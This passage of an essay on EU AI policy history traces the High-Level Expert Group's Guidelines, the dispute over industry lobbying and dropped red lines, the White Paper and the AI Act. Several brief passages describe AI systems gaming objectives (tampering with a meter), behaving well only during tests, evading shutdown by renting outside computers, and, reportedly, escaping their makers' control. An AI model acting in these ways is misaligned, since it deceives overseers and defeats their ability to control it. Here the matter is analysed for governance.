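*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, published in January 2019 during the consultation on the draft, criticised the split between near-term and long-term camps. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote it while working at two Cambridge centres that study AI and existential risk. They argued that the two sets of concerns are connected, because present problems can grow as the technology advances and early policies shape later ones. For example, a rule that lets a person overrule a hospital's diagnostic system sets a precedent for more powerful systems.

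The connection can also be social. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present-day AI can worsen other existential risks, even if nobody builds an unaligned AGI. Loi and colleagues describe a similar path, in which human rights violations weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a threat to everyone. They complain that existential-risk researchers neglect this path because it is hard to model. The critics and some of the people they criticise both want research on such paths.

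Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone went further in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020). They argued that the two labels mix up four questions: how advanced the AI is, when its effects occur, how certain they are, and how extreme. Three examples show how the answers can come apart:

| Question | Biased hiring software | Personalised propaganda that slowly weakens elections | Self-improving AGI, as seen in 2019 |
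|---|---|---|---|
| How advanced is the AI? | Already in use | Already in use | Far more advanced |
| When do the effects occur? | Now | Over decades | Unknown |
| How certain are they? | Well documented | Disputed | Speculative |
| How extreme could they be? | Serious for those affected | Very serious for a whole country | Possibly the end of humanity |

The heading "Potential longer-term concerns" covers only the second question, about timing, although the members disagreed mainly about the third. With separate labels, a member could have accepted that AGI was speculative and still classed it as extreme, without taking a position on when it might arrive.

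Charlotte Stix, who coordinated the expert group for a time, and Matthijs Maas proposed in 2021 that the camps cooperate without settling their differences. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Judges often agree on a verdict while disagreeing about the principle behind it. Similarly, two people can both support independent testing of powerful AI, one because the systems might discriminate and the other because they might escape control.

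In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background, 2020), Metzinger and Coeckelbergh supported checks on AI systems before sale. They objected to limiting these checks to a few high-risk sectors, arguing that "levels of risk evolve over time". They did not mention AGI or conscious machines, so readers could support their demand whether they worried about either or thought both absurd.

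People on both sides signed the longer-term passage in the final Guidelines, but its structure is almost the reverse of an agreement of this kind. Stix and Maas wanted people to agree on a specific measure without stating their reasons, whereas the experts agreed on a general reason for assessments but not on what to assess. Sunstein calls this an "incompletely specified agreement", in which people accept a principle but do not agree on what it requires in a particular case. Such agreements are common in constitutions, where courts later work out the details. The Guidelines had no court to do this, and the footnote left each reader free to decide that there was nothing to assess.

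An agreement in Stix and Maas's sense would have needed a task both camps wanted done. One candidate was research into whether a system keeps its intended goals when it learns or modifies itself after release. A hospital needs to know this about diagnostic software that updates itself nightly, and the same question was behind the draft's footnote on AGI.

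## Industry influence and the removal of red lines

The best-known explanation for the weaknesses of the Guidelines is that companies watered them down. Klöver and Fanta made this case in April 2019 in "Industry defuses ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence", which covers both the shortening of the longer-term passage and the removal of "red lines", meaning absolute bans on certain uses of AI. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory still described the expert group as dominated by industry in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023). The evidence of industry influence is fairly strong for the red lines but weak for the longer-term passage.

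### Who sat in the group

Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 including lobbying associations, which was half of the group's 52 members. They counted only four ethics specialists and ten consumer and civil-rights organisations. Metzinger had used similar figures in his March 2019 slides. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), an investigation of the members' ties to technology companies, gives a lower figure for civil society.

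| Count | Industry | Academia | Civil society | Public bodies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger, March 2019 | 23 | 19 | 10 | No separate figure | 52 |
| Klöver and Fanta, April 2019 | 23, or 26 with lobbying associations | No total | 10 | No separate figure | 52 |
| EUobserver, 2022 | 26 | 21 | 6 | 3 | 56 |

These counts are inconsistent. Metzinger's categories already add up to 52, so the three lobbyists whom Klöver and Fanta add to industry must have been counted in another category, most likely civil society. He also has no category for public bodies, although the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights and the EESC each had a seat. The number of consumer and civil-rights organisations was therefore probably closer to EUobserver's six than to ten. Klöver and Fanta were about right on industry's share but overstated civil society's.

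The European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) confirm the original total of 52, with 44 members present and 8 absent, but do not list their employers. EUobserver's count of 56 probably includes people who joined later. AlgorithmWatch left the group in October 2018, and the Commission's *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* allowed officials to replace anyone who missed two meetings in a row.

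VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board* lists 15 companies, including Bosch, BMW, Google and IBM. The figure of 23 for industry must also include smaller firms and investors. It probably includes Jaan Tallinn, the member with the closest ties to existential-risk research, because the group listed him under his investment firm.

The number of ethicists depends on who counts as one. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Appointed To High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* includes Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law and legal philosophy, while Klöver and Fanta call Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist, an ethicist. Counting both, along with Coeckelbergh, Floridi and Metzinger, there were at least five, a small minority in a group that was writing ethics guidelines. A Commission spokesperson told EUobserver that the group's work "didn't only focus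 on ethics".

Counting members also understates industry's influence. The software company SAP had its own AI expert in the group, the trade body DigitalEurope also represented it, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on SAP's supervisory board. EUobserver found that at least nine members from universities and civil society belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. It also reports that, according to internal documents, the Commission originally planned to have more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones. The European Trade Union Confederation got a seat only after a subsidiary union withdrew to make room for it.

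### How the red lines disappeared

At the group's first meeting, members raised concerns about uses of AI such as military systems and discussed norms for what people should and should not do with it, according to the European Commission's minutes. The Commission's slides for the October 2018 meeting in Helsinki list an 80-minute session called "Red Lines (Urs & Thomas)". The names refer to Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, and Thomas Metzinger.

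Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Bergmann had the job of defining what nobody should ever do with AI in Europe. They held several workshops and proposed a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated facial identification, and AI systems that conceal what they are. These subjects remained in the Guidelines as "critical concerns", but the final text does not contain the terms "red lines" or "non-negotiable".

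According to EUobserver's investigation, Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, told Metzinger after several meetings to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Metzinger said that members from industry had threatened to leave the group if the word stayed in the text.

Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told Klöver and Fanta that industry members were keen to play down the risks of AI. She said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, had made sure that the text presented AI favourably and that the term "red lines" disappeared. DigitalEurope's 65 member companies included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta and did not answer EUobserver's questions, though EUobserver quotes her describing the group as "very diverse".

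These accounts come from members who lost the argument, and nobody has published transcripts of the meetings to confirm them. AlgorithmWatch, which published the English version of Klöver and Fanta's article, was also a former member of the group. Still, the accounts are fairly convincing. Metzinger and Pachl represented different interests but describe the same pressure, and the Helsinki agenda confirms that Metzinger and Bergmann had the assignment. On the last day of the final meeting, before the Guidelines were public, Metzinger also used his slides to complain about the missing red lines.

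DigitalEurope's own statements suggest similar priorities. When the group finished its work, DigitalEurope's *High-Level Expert Group points to lack of skills, data and infrastructure* (2020) reported that the group had concluded that Europeans were "well protected from potential harm or discrimination" and that the main obstacles were shortages of skills, data and infrastructure. This matches the emphasis that Pachl attributed to Bonefeld-Dahl, though it does not prove what Bonefeld-Dahl did in 2019.

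Companies did not get everything they wanted. According to EUobserver's sources, Google's representative, Jakob Uszkoreit, proposed copying part of Google's own ethics guidelines into the text. Other members angrily refused because they thought Google did not follow its guidelines in practice. Bergmann, who worked on the red lines, also came from a company.

### What the final text still rules out

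Metzinger overstated the change when he told Klöver and Fanta, "There are no more non-negotiable ethical principles in this document." As Smuha points out, the final Guidelines still treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, and Metzinger acknowledges in his own slides that some conflicts may have no acceptable trade-off.

However, an absolute right is less specific than a red line. Suppose a city wants to score its residents on their behaviour and give high scorers faster access to public housing. A red line against citizen scoring would prohibit this. Under the final Guidelines, the city has to ask whether its plan violates human dignity, and it could decide that a mild version with a right of appeal does not. The rule that an unacceptable system should not proceed "in that form" also lets the city change the design and try again. The city might reach the right answer, but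 the people making the judgment would be the ones who want the system.

A general rule about dignity can apply to harmful uses that nobody foresaw in 2018, which a list of banned uses would not cover. The Guidelines could have included both, so the general rule was not a reason to remove the specific bans.

### The charge of ethics washing

In April 2019 Metzinger accused industry of "ethics washing", which he defined in his slides as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He applied the term to politicians as well as companies. Wagner had already used it in 2018 in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*.

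Metzinger's newspaper article on the Guidelines, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reprints in part, calls them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". In it he describes the story of trustworthy AI as a way to develop future markets, and ethics debates as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy. He also calls the Guidelines the best text in the world on their subject. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reports that he repeated both judgments the same month at a conference of university leaders in Paris. The two judgments are consistent, since he thought the United States and China had produced nothing comparable.

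He also did not object to making money from ethics. In an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine for academics, he said that the basic European idea was exactly right. He thought Europe would often lag behind Silicon Valley and China, but that trustworthy technology might become its selling point. His complaint was that the Guidelines used the language of ethics without enough ethical content.

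Metzinger wanted universities to take over the debate, and he proposed spending an eighth of the EU's investment on an ethics centre and a network across European universities. He represented the European University Association and its 850 universities in the group, according to a note in Metzinger and Coeckelbergh's *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*. His proposal may still have been a good one, but those universities stood to gain from it, so company representatives were not the only members whose employers or sponsors had an interest in the outcome.

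The best evidence of delay concerns the group's Recommendations. Klöver and Fanta report that the experts interrupted their discussion of laws in November 2018 because they feared that the Guidelines would not be ready in time. Work on voluntary ethics therefore displaced work on regulation for several months, which suited companies that wanted to avoid new laws. But the short timetable is enough to explain the interruption, and the group still published the Recommendations in June 2019, by the original deadline.

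Smuha denies that the Guidelines were a substitute for law. The document states that it is not meant to replace or deter regulation, and the Commission had asked the same experts to advise on binding rules in the Recommendations. She also notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, had already promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. This is good evidence that the ethics debate did not stop regulation, but it does not show whether companies had hoped it would.

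### Smuha's defence of the group

Smuha's main answer to critics of voluntary guidelines is that the Commission had asked for them, so she considers it wrong to blame the experts. The group's mandate, reproduced in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), was to propose ethics guidelines and make recommendations.

This is a fair defence of the members, but it does not explain the missing red lines, because a voluntary document can still contain absolute bans. A doctors' association can tell its members never to take part in torture, even if it cannot punish those who do. The defence also leaves the Commission open to criticism, since it chose both the task and the members. Molavi (2019), in a critical reply to Smuha, questioned the group's diversity and argued for effective red lines and a focus on law enforcement.

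Smuha also argues that the consensus rule prevented any one stakeholder group from imposing its views on the others. This is true of adding text but less so of removing it, because a determined minority can refuse to accept a sentence until the others give it up. If Metzinger's account of the ultimatum is correct, industry only had to make keeping the red lines seem more trouble than dropping them, without persuading anyone that they were a bad idea.

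The members could have voted if consensus had failed, but a vote might not have kept the red lines either. If all 26 industry members had voted together, the other 26 could at best have tied. If half the group had walked out, the Commission would have been left with guidelines that many of the companies they were meant for had publicly rejected.

Some members from outside industry were happy with the result. Catelijne Muller, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Virginia Dignum, who founded the Dutch responsible-AI organisation ALLAI, said in its *EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI presented at the EU Digital Day* that they were proud of their contribution. Two months later, despite industry's presence, the group took a firmer public position on some of the same uses. It spoke out against mass surveillance, lethal weapons and the rating of citizens, according to Agence Europe's *Expert Group on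 Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues*.

### What members had in common

The most detailed empirical study of the group is political scientist Nicola Palladino's 2021 article *The role of the epistemic communities in the 'constitutionalization' of the Internet*. Palladino asked whether the group's members formed an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal.

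He first used the members' CVs to connect any two people who had belonged to the same organisation. This linked 29 members in one large network and 7, all from private firms, in a small one. The other 16 had no such ties and included the highest concentration of civil society organisations. People from companies and universities were thus more likely to know each other already, an advantage that a count of members does not show.

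Palladino then collected articles, reports and statements by 40 of the members, mostly from before the group existed, and coded the ideas in them. The most common idea was that AI has both potential and risks, which he found for 28 members, followed by human-centred AI, with 25. He found a real difference of opinion only on regulation. Business members warned against heavy-handed rules, while civil society and the more politically engaged members wanted new legislation. Even here, he thought the two sides were closer than in earlier debates about technology.

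This supports the claim that industry opposed red lines, since an absolute ban is about as restrictive as a rule can be. But the study cannot show whose views prevailed or how, because it examines what members wrote elsewhere. It may also make members look more united than they were, because a company and a consumer organisation can both write that AI has potential and risks and still want very different laws.

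Palladino does not list general AI or long-term risk among the most widely shared ideas. However, he found that most members of one cluster in the large network had worked for IBM, and that two members of the same cluster belonged to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. These connections do not fit a simple contrast between industry and people worried about AGI.

### Why the dispute over AGI was different

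Smuha says that divisions on the most controversial points often did not follow stakeholder groups, and gives AGI and the principle of beneficence as examples. She does not mention red lines, so her remark does not contradict Metzinger and Pachl on that subject. But it is evidence against extending their explanation to the longer-term passage. Klöver and Fanta name only two members who opposed that passage, Dignum and Floridi, and both were academics.

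Companies also had less at stake in the draft passage on AGI than in a ban on facial identification. The ban would have threatened products that some of them already sold or planned to sell. The AGI passage called only for attention and research, and no company in 2019 had an AGI to sell. A few companies, including Google through DeepMind, were trying to build one and might have worried about later restrictions. Others may have disliked any mention of catastrophe because it could frighten customers. These motives are plausible, but neither Pachl nor Metzinger described an industry ultimatum over AGI in the interviews they gave about the red lines.

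Industry could have influenced the group indirectly by funding academics. EUobserver reports that Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's laboratory at Oxford, and that in 2019 he joined Google's advisory council on AI, which the company cancelled a week after announcing it. Floridi replied that he did all his work "with full academic freedom and without influence from funders". Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher in Toronto who has compared the lobbying of technology and tobacco companies, said that funding can make views friendlier to industry more common in universities and among policy advisers without changing anyone's mind, because critics of the industry are less likely to apply for its money.

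Abdalla's point may help explain which academics became prominent enough for the Commission to choose them, but it is less helpful in explaining their views on AGI. Floridi had published his objections to superintelligence by 2015, and they concern its plausibility, not companies' interests. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation in the expert group, also took money from technology companies, yet it says it pushed for red lines and criticised industry's dominance.

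Allies on regulation could also differ about the distant future, since someone can want much stricter rules for companies without believing that AGI is a serious concern. Coeckelbergh, whose work deals mostly with AI already in use, joined Metzinger in 2020 to criticise the Commission's plans as too weak. The summary published with their German article raised the question of whether the group's ethicists had been only a fig leaf.

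Industry may still have made the longer-term passage easier to cut. The Center for Data Innovation had asked for its removal, and Metzinger later recalled that both industrial lobbyists and experts had dismissed artificial consciousness. Pachl describes members who played down the risks of AI in general, and they were unlikely to defend a passage about the most speculative ones. But even without companies, the group would have included Dignum, Floridi and Metzinger, who disagreed about whether AGI belonged in the text.

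## The policy recommendations and the assessment list, 2019 to 2020

The members who had disagreed over AGI still had to write a second report, the Recommendations. It was for governments, which can fund research, ban a technology or make rules for every laboratory. The first task in the group's mandate, as EU Monitor reproduces it, was also to advise on mid- to long-term matters, so the Recommendations were a better place than the Guidelines for a member to raise AGI.

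### How the group wrote the Recommendations

The experts began work on the Guidelines and the Recommendations together. At a workshop in September 2018, they treated trust as a theme of both, according to the European Commission's *Report of the AI HLEG workshop on 20 September 2018*. Klöver and Fanta report that the experts then postponed their discussion of laws to finish the Guidelines. The last meeting on the Guidelines was in March 2019, about 14 weeks before the Recommendations came out on 26 June.

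The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* contains 33 recommendations to the EU institutions and the Member States. Four chapters cover society, companies, the public sector and research, where the experts hoped for benefits. Four more cover data and infrastructure, skills, regulation and funding, which they thought those areas needed. The experts wanted governments to buy trustworthy AI and set standards, as well as make laws.

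According to Agence Europe, the group planned to present the text at the first meeting of the European AI Alliance as "An agenda for the next Commission". A Commission serves for five years, so the group had little reason to discuss technologies that the draft Guidelines had placed in the very distant future.

### What the experts asked of governments

*Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by ALLAI, which three of the group's members founded, counts over 100 separate proposals and highlights 15. Several of them could reduce catastrophic risks, whether or not the experts intended this.

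The most general recommendation is risk-based regulation, under which rules become stricter as the severity or probability of harm increases. For especially risky AI, the experts wanted to apply the precautionary principle, as the managers' association CEC had in its response to the draft Guidelines. This restores much of the link between effort and expected impact that the Guidelines had dropped from the Asilomar principles. A government that took AGI seriously could have cited the group's advice to support strict rules.

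To apply the recommendation, someone must first judge how risky a system is, and the members had disagreed about the risk of AGI. Two officials could both follow the recommendation and still treat a laboratory trying to build AGI differently. One might put the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 and demand a licence, while the other might consider the whole idea science fiction and demand nothing.

The experts were more specific about autonomous weapons. *Will the EU face AI's ethical, legal and political challenges*, from COMECE, which represents the Catholic bishops' conferences of the EU, reports that they asked Member States to join the international debate on restricting such weapons. They also wanted military and civilian scientists to discuss a possible moratorium on developing offensive ones. ALLAI's list also mentions lethal cyber weapons. Both kinds of weapon could contribute to a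 catastrophe. Armed drones that react to each other within seconds might turn a border incident into a war before any officer understood what had happened, and a cyberattack on hospitals and power grids could kill large numbers of people. A moratorium on development would stop a technology before anyone could use it, which some people who fear AGI also want, but the experts asked only for a debate about one.

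The group also wanted governments to ban the mass scoring of individuals and to refrain from disproportionate surveillance. VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019) quotes its warning that an AI system that watched everyone would be "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels". Some existential-risk researchers would agree, because such a system could help a dictatorship last indefinitely. Dictatorships usually end when opponents organise or the ruling circle splits, but a regime that could detect every conspiracy early might prevent both. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would count as an existential risk even if it killed nobody. Limits on surveillance would make such a regime harder to build, even if governments adopted them only to protect privacy.

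According to COMECE, the experts opposed legal personality for AI systems and robots. This partly addresses a concern in the draft Guidelines that artificial moral agents would make it hard to hold anyone responsible. If a care robot lied to a patient, a court would have to look for a responsible manufacturer, hospital or programmer, because the robot could not be a legal person. Denying robots legal personality would not help control their behaviour, however.

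Two other proposals could have continued the work that the draft's passage on longer-term risk had asked for. One was to monitor the impact of AI. This is narrower than Catelijne Muller's 2017 proposal to watch for "gamechangers", which included striking advances in AI's abilities. Impact becomes visible only after people use a system, and the hypothetical data-centre system described earlier would have an excellent record until it caused harm.

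The other was to create 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university, as Mark Coeckelbergh and Thomas Metzinger recall in Tagesspiegel Background. They imagined professors who would interpret research results and convene public debates. Some would probably have studied machine consciousness or AGI, and they could have done so for decades without needing the agreement of the group's 52 members. It is more doubtful that an ethics professor could find out whether a program's goals survive when it rewrites its own code, because that is a technical question that needs computer scientists.

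### Criticism from two directions

Access Now, the digital-rights organisation, criticised the Recommendations on the day they appeared, although its policy manager, Fanny Hidvegi, was a member of the group. In *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, Access Now welcomed the calls for a ban on citizen scoring and for specific criteria for red lines, but objected mainly that the experts' overriding aim was to get companies and public bodies to use as much AI as possible, as soon as possible. Hidvegi wanted "clarity on safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms" instead.

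Her objection concerns human rights, but it also applies to larger dangers. Maximum uptake would bring on the Collingridge dilemma sooner, because hospitals, banks and ministries would come to depend on the technology before anyone had found its faults.

Metzinger publicly condemned the document too, according to Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019). The same article criticizes the experts for often recommending only "further study". *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*, a Verge report reposted by Access Now, also describes the proposals on scoring and surveillance as among the relatively few concrete ones. The criticism is fair for present-day surveillance, since the cameras already existed, but a well-funded programme of further study would have provided most of what the draft Guidelines called for on AGI.

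Industry's allies thought the experts had gone too far. In *EU AI Recommendations Err By Doubling Down on Ethics*, Chivot (2019), an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, approved of the plans to retain skilled people and move research into products. But Chivot thought the recommendations focused too much on ethics and should have included reform of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The British trade association techUK objected to a suggested mandatory assessment for private AI systems that could significantly affect human lives (Wired-Gov, *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, 2019). The assessment could have mattered for catastrophic risk because whether a system needed one would have depended on its possible effects on people, not on the industry using it.

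Veale, a digital policy scholar at University College London, made the fullest academic criticism in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (2020). He found serious deficits in how the experts framed AI and in whose expertise they represented. He also thought they failed to acknowledge the power and infrastructure behind modern information economies.

Infrastructure here includes the data centres and software platforms that other people's products depend on, so whoever controls it can influence what others build. Veale writes about the existing economy, but control over infrastructure also matters for AGI. The data-centre system becomes hard to stop because it can rent computers from outside suppliers, but those suppliers could notice and refuse. Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield had very different worries from Veale, but they too had directed the group's attention to infrastructure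 when they suggested monitoring specialised hardware in their response to the draft Guidelines.

### The revised assessment list and the sector paper

The Commission extended the group's mandate by a year, mainly to complete two practical documents. One was the revised assessment list, which was due in early 2020 according to Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* and appeared in July 2020 as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). The list keeps the seven requirements and remains voluntary.

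One question in ALTAI comes close to the central worry about AGI. Developers whose system keeps learning after release should consider what could go wrong if it finds novel or unusual ways to score well on its objective function, the measure of success it tries to maximise. The engineers in the data-centre example would have to ask how a system might lower the measured electricity bill without saving electricity. It might tamper with the meter, for example, so a careful team would protect the meter. The questions about failure in the December 2018 list had not covered systems that score well in unintended ways.

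The question applies only to systems that keep learning, so it does not cover a system that acquired the wrong goal in training and stopped learning before its release. It also relies on engineers to imagine the loopholes, which is a weakness if the system is better at finding them. Even so, it gave developers with no interest in AGI a practical reason to think about misdirected goals, which the final version of the longer-term passage did not.

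The second document applied the Recommendations to the public sector, healthcare, and manufacturing with the Internet of Things (everyday objects and machines connected to the internet). Such advice is useful to a hospital manager, but it has the same limit as the Guidelines' focus on context, because a general system doesn't belong to any single sector.

The group never published the "regular assessments" of longer-term concerns that the Guidelines recommended. The European Commission lists the group's deliverables as the Guidelines, the Recommendations, ALTAI and the sector paper, none of which is such an assessment. The Guidelines never specified who should carry out the assessments, so the group did not break a promise. After July 2020 there was no expert group left to do them. The members who cared most about the subject did not publicly complain about this that spring. When Coeckelbergh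 and Metzinger listed what the Commission had ignored, they named the professorships and autonomous weapons but not the assessments.

### The White Paper's test for high-risk AI

By then the Commission had set out its own plans. In its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* of 19 February 2020, it proposed binding requirements for high-risk AI, with checks before a system reaches the market. An application would normally count as high-risk only if it met two conditions. It had to belong to a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and the particular use had to be risky too. The Commission made exceptions for some uses in any sector, including recruitment and remote biometric identification. Four examples show how the test works:

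| System | Listed sector? | Risky use? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that diagnoses cancer in a hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software that books appointments in the same hospital | Yes | Normally not | No |
| Software that ranks applicants for jobs in a toy shop | No | Yes | Yes, as an exception |
| The data-centre system described earlier | No | Yes, though nobody has noticed | No |

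The data-centre system falls outside the rules because its owner only consumes electricity. If an electricity company used the same software to run the grid, the rules would apply. Yet the danger comes from the system's capabilities and objective, which are the same in both cases.

Coeckelbergh and Metzinger made a related objection two months after the White Paper appeared. They feared that companies could use the distinction between high-risk and low-risk sectors as a "Trojan horse" to bring in anything not clearly labelled high-risk. The harms might then emerge in unexpected fields or "only in the medium term". For instance, a companion app for lonely adults might cheer up its users for the first year but leave them without friends after ten years. Such an app would not fall under any listed sector, and its harm would not show up in a check before sale.

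They wanted the Commission to drop the sector limit. This would help more with the first problem than the second, because an assessor could examine the companion app whatever its sector but could not observe its tenth year in advance. The checks, as they described them, also applied to AI sold on the European market, but the data-centre company built its system for its own use and does not sell it. A laboratory working on AGI could also use its system internally for years without selling it.

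Autonomous weapons had disappeared from the Commission's plans. Coeckelbergh and Metzinger recalled that the European Parliament had voted 566 to 47 in 2018 for negotiations on a binding ban, and they asked whether the arms industry had intervened, but offered no evidence that it had. A simpler explanation is that the White Paper dealt mainly with products on the EU's internal market, while defence is largely a matter for the Member States.

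The White Paper was also weaker on facial recognition than a draft that leaked in January. According to MIT Technology Review, the draft had suggested a five-year moratorium in public spaces, but the final text called only for a "broad European debate". Veale told the magazine that the change did not surprise him, because the Commission often takes more extreme positions in early drafts as a tactic.

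Coeckelbergh and Metzinger complained that the Commission wrote the White Paper without direct input from the expert group, and that members had to read about it in the press. This limits the group's responsibility for the paper's contents. The experts had asked for rules that depend on risk, and the Commission adopted a cruder version with only two risk levels.

### What existential-risk organisations told the Commission

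The consultation on the White Paper drew over 1,200 replies by June 2020, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes findings from public consultation on AI*. Researchers from three of the best-known organisations in the existential-risk field took part. They largely supported the Commission's plan and argued for it in the Commission's own language.

One reply came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Nick Bostrom had developed much of the theory of superintelligence. Its *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) covers the scope of regulation, compliance and international effects. In the summary, the Centre warned that accidents and misuse could undermine the trust that the AI industry needs to flourish. The expert group had made much the same argument for Trustworthy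 AI.

Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) sent a more detailed reply from Cambridge, *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI*, in which they asked the Commission above all not to weaken its framework. They introduced themselves as academic researchers on AI and named the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but not the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which published the response on its website. Their long list of possible harms included "advanced systems that are difficult to understand and control", between failures of critical infrastructure and job losses.

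The Cambridge researchers, unlike Coeckelbergh and Metzinger, defended the sector test as a sensible first step. Regulators could start where lives and liberty were most obviously at stake, find out whether the checks worked, and then extend them. The disagreement is partly about politics. The Cambridge researchers had the better strategy if the Commission was likely to expand a modest system later, but the two ethicists were right to attack it at once if companies were going to treat the first version as an upper limit.

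Several of the extensions that Belfield and colleagues proposed would have made the framework better at dealing with powerful general systems:

- More than two tiers of risk, so that the strictest rules could apply to the most dangerous systems without burdening the rest.
- Attention to scale. If a recommendation system changes the vote of one user in 1,000, it changes 5 votes among 5,000 users and 40,000 among 40 million.
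- Requirements for companies that supply multi-purpose AI components. Otherwise a firm could sell one language model to hospitals, advertisers and game studios, and only the hospitals would have to answer for it.
- Records of the computing power that developers use to build and test a system.

The last proposal was a small administrative change that could have large effects. Belfield and colleagues considered computing power as important to progress in AI as data or better algorithms. It is also easier to measure than intelligence or intentions. Nothing in the sector test would lead an authority to ask about a company's use of computing power. With records of that use, an authority could notice that one company had used a hundred times as much as any other and ask what it had built, even if the product was a video game.

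The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had helped to found, addressed the future more explicitly in its *Additional Comments on the White Paper* (2020). It urged the Commission to resist companies that wanted weaker rules, and wrote that it would be "negligent and short-sighted" to revise the law without considering the types of AI that were likely to become common. It also cited an open letter on foresight that AI researchers and policy experts had signed.

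Its main example was a system that keeps learning after the customer buys it. The institute distinguished two kinds. A voice assistant may learn from all its users through one central model, which the manufacturer can inspect. Office-cleaning robots that are disconnected from the network each learn separately in their own building, so a thousand robots that were identical in the factory gradually become different from one another.

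A single check before sale provides little information about either product a few years later. The institute therefore wanted officials to set the date of the next assessment at each check, based on how much the system was learning and how far its surroundings differed from its training. It suggested anonymous audits of a random sample of the cleaning robots.

This is a more modest version of the draft Guidelines' worry about self-improving AGI. The institute started with the ordinary learning systems that the draft footnote had set aside, so an official could accept its proposal without believing in AGI. Reassessment would detect a robot that had learned to throw away full coffee cups, but it might miss one that behaves well during tests, like the data-centre system.

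The institute also wanted to close a gap in liability law. Under EU rules, a producer could escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge available when the product went on sale. The institute argued that this defence should not protect makers of self-learning systems, because everyone knows that such systems can develop in unforeseen ways, even if the exact fault may be a surprise.

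Stricter liability gives companies a good reason to monitor their products, but it works poorly for the largest risks. A company worth €1 billion can lose at most €1 billion in court. If its system might cause €10 trillion in damage, as in the earlier invented example, the company would bear at most one ten-thousandth of the loss. After an extinction, there would be no courts at all. For risks of that size, a government has to intervene before the harm occurs.

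## How catastrophic risk later entered EU AI law

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nine months after the expert group ended its work. The proposal drew heavily on the group's work but contained nothing on the dangers described in the group's longer-term passage. By late 2026 the Commission was using the finished Act to question two American laboratories about AI systems that had escaped their makers' control. Comparing the two periods helps show which obstacles mattered in 2019.

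### The proposal of April 2021

The experts had recommended rules that become stricter as the risk grows, and the Commission proposed four risk levels in place of the White Paper's two. The proposal would ban a few practices, set strict requirements for high-risk systems, require disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and impose no new requirements on other systems. The bans covered citizen scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by the police. Both subjects had been on the list of red lines that Metzinger and Bergmann drew up for the group.

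The Commission wrote in its explanatory memorandum that it had derived the high-risk requirements from the Guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. Human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency became legal duties, and accountability became mostly a matter of records and documentation. The Commission left much of the requirement on societal and environmental well-being, under which the Guidelines mentioned future generations, to voluntary codes of conduct.

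Like the group, the Commission judged a system by its use. Software was high-risk if its maker intended it for a purpose such as marking exams or screening job applicants. If a company sold a language model for no particular purpose and a customer turned it into a hiring tool, the customer had all the duties that came with a high-risk system. The data-centre system described earlier would still have been outside the rules, because the list of high-risk purposes did not include cutting electricity bills.

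### General-purpose AI enters the negotiations

The Future of Life Institute responded in August 2021 by asking lawmakers to cover general-purpose systems. It argued that the burden would otherwise fall on the smaller European firms that build products on them. Suppose one company sells 1,000 others a language model that is biased against older job applicants. The seller could retrain the model once, but the customers could not retrain it, so each would have to find a workaround. The argument does not depend on fear of AGI, so a small software firm could accept it too.

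In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the talks between member states, added an article on general-purpose systems to the draft AI Act, mainly to exempt them. France proposed duties for their developers the next spring. On 6 December 2022 ministers agreed that such systems should meet some of the high-risk requirements if customers might use them in high-risk ways. Corporate Europe Observatory's 2023 report on lobbying describes how Google and Microsoft tried to keep the duties on their customers instead.

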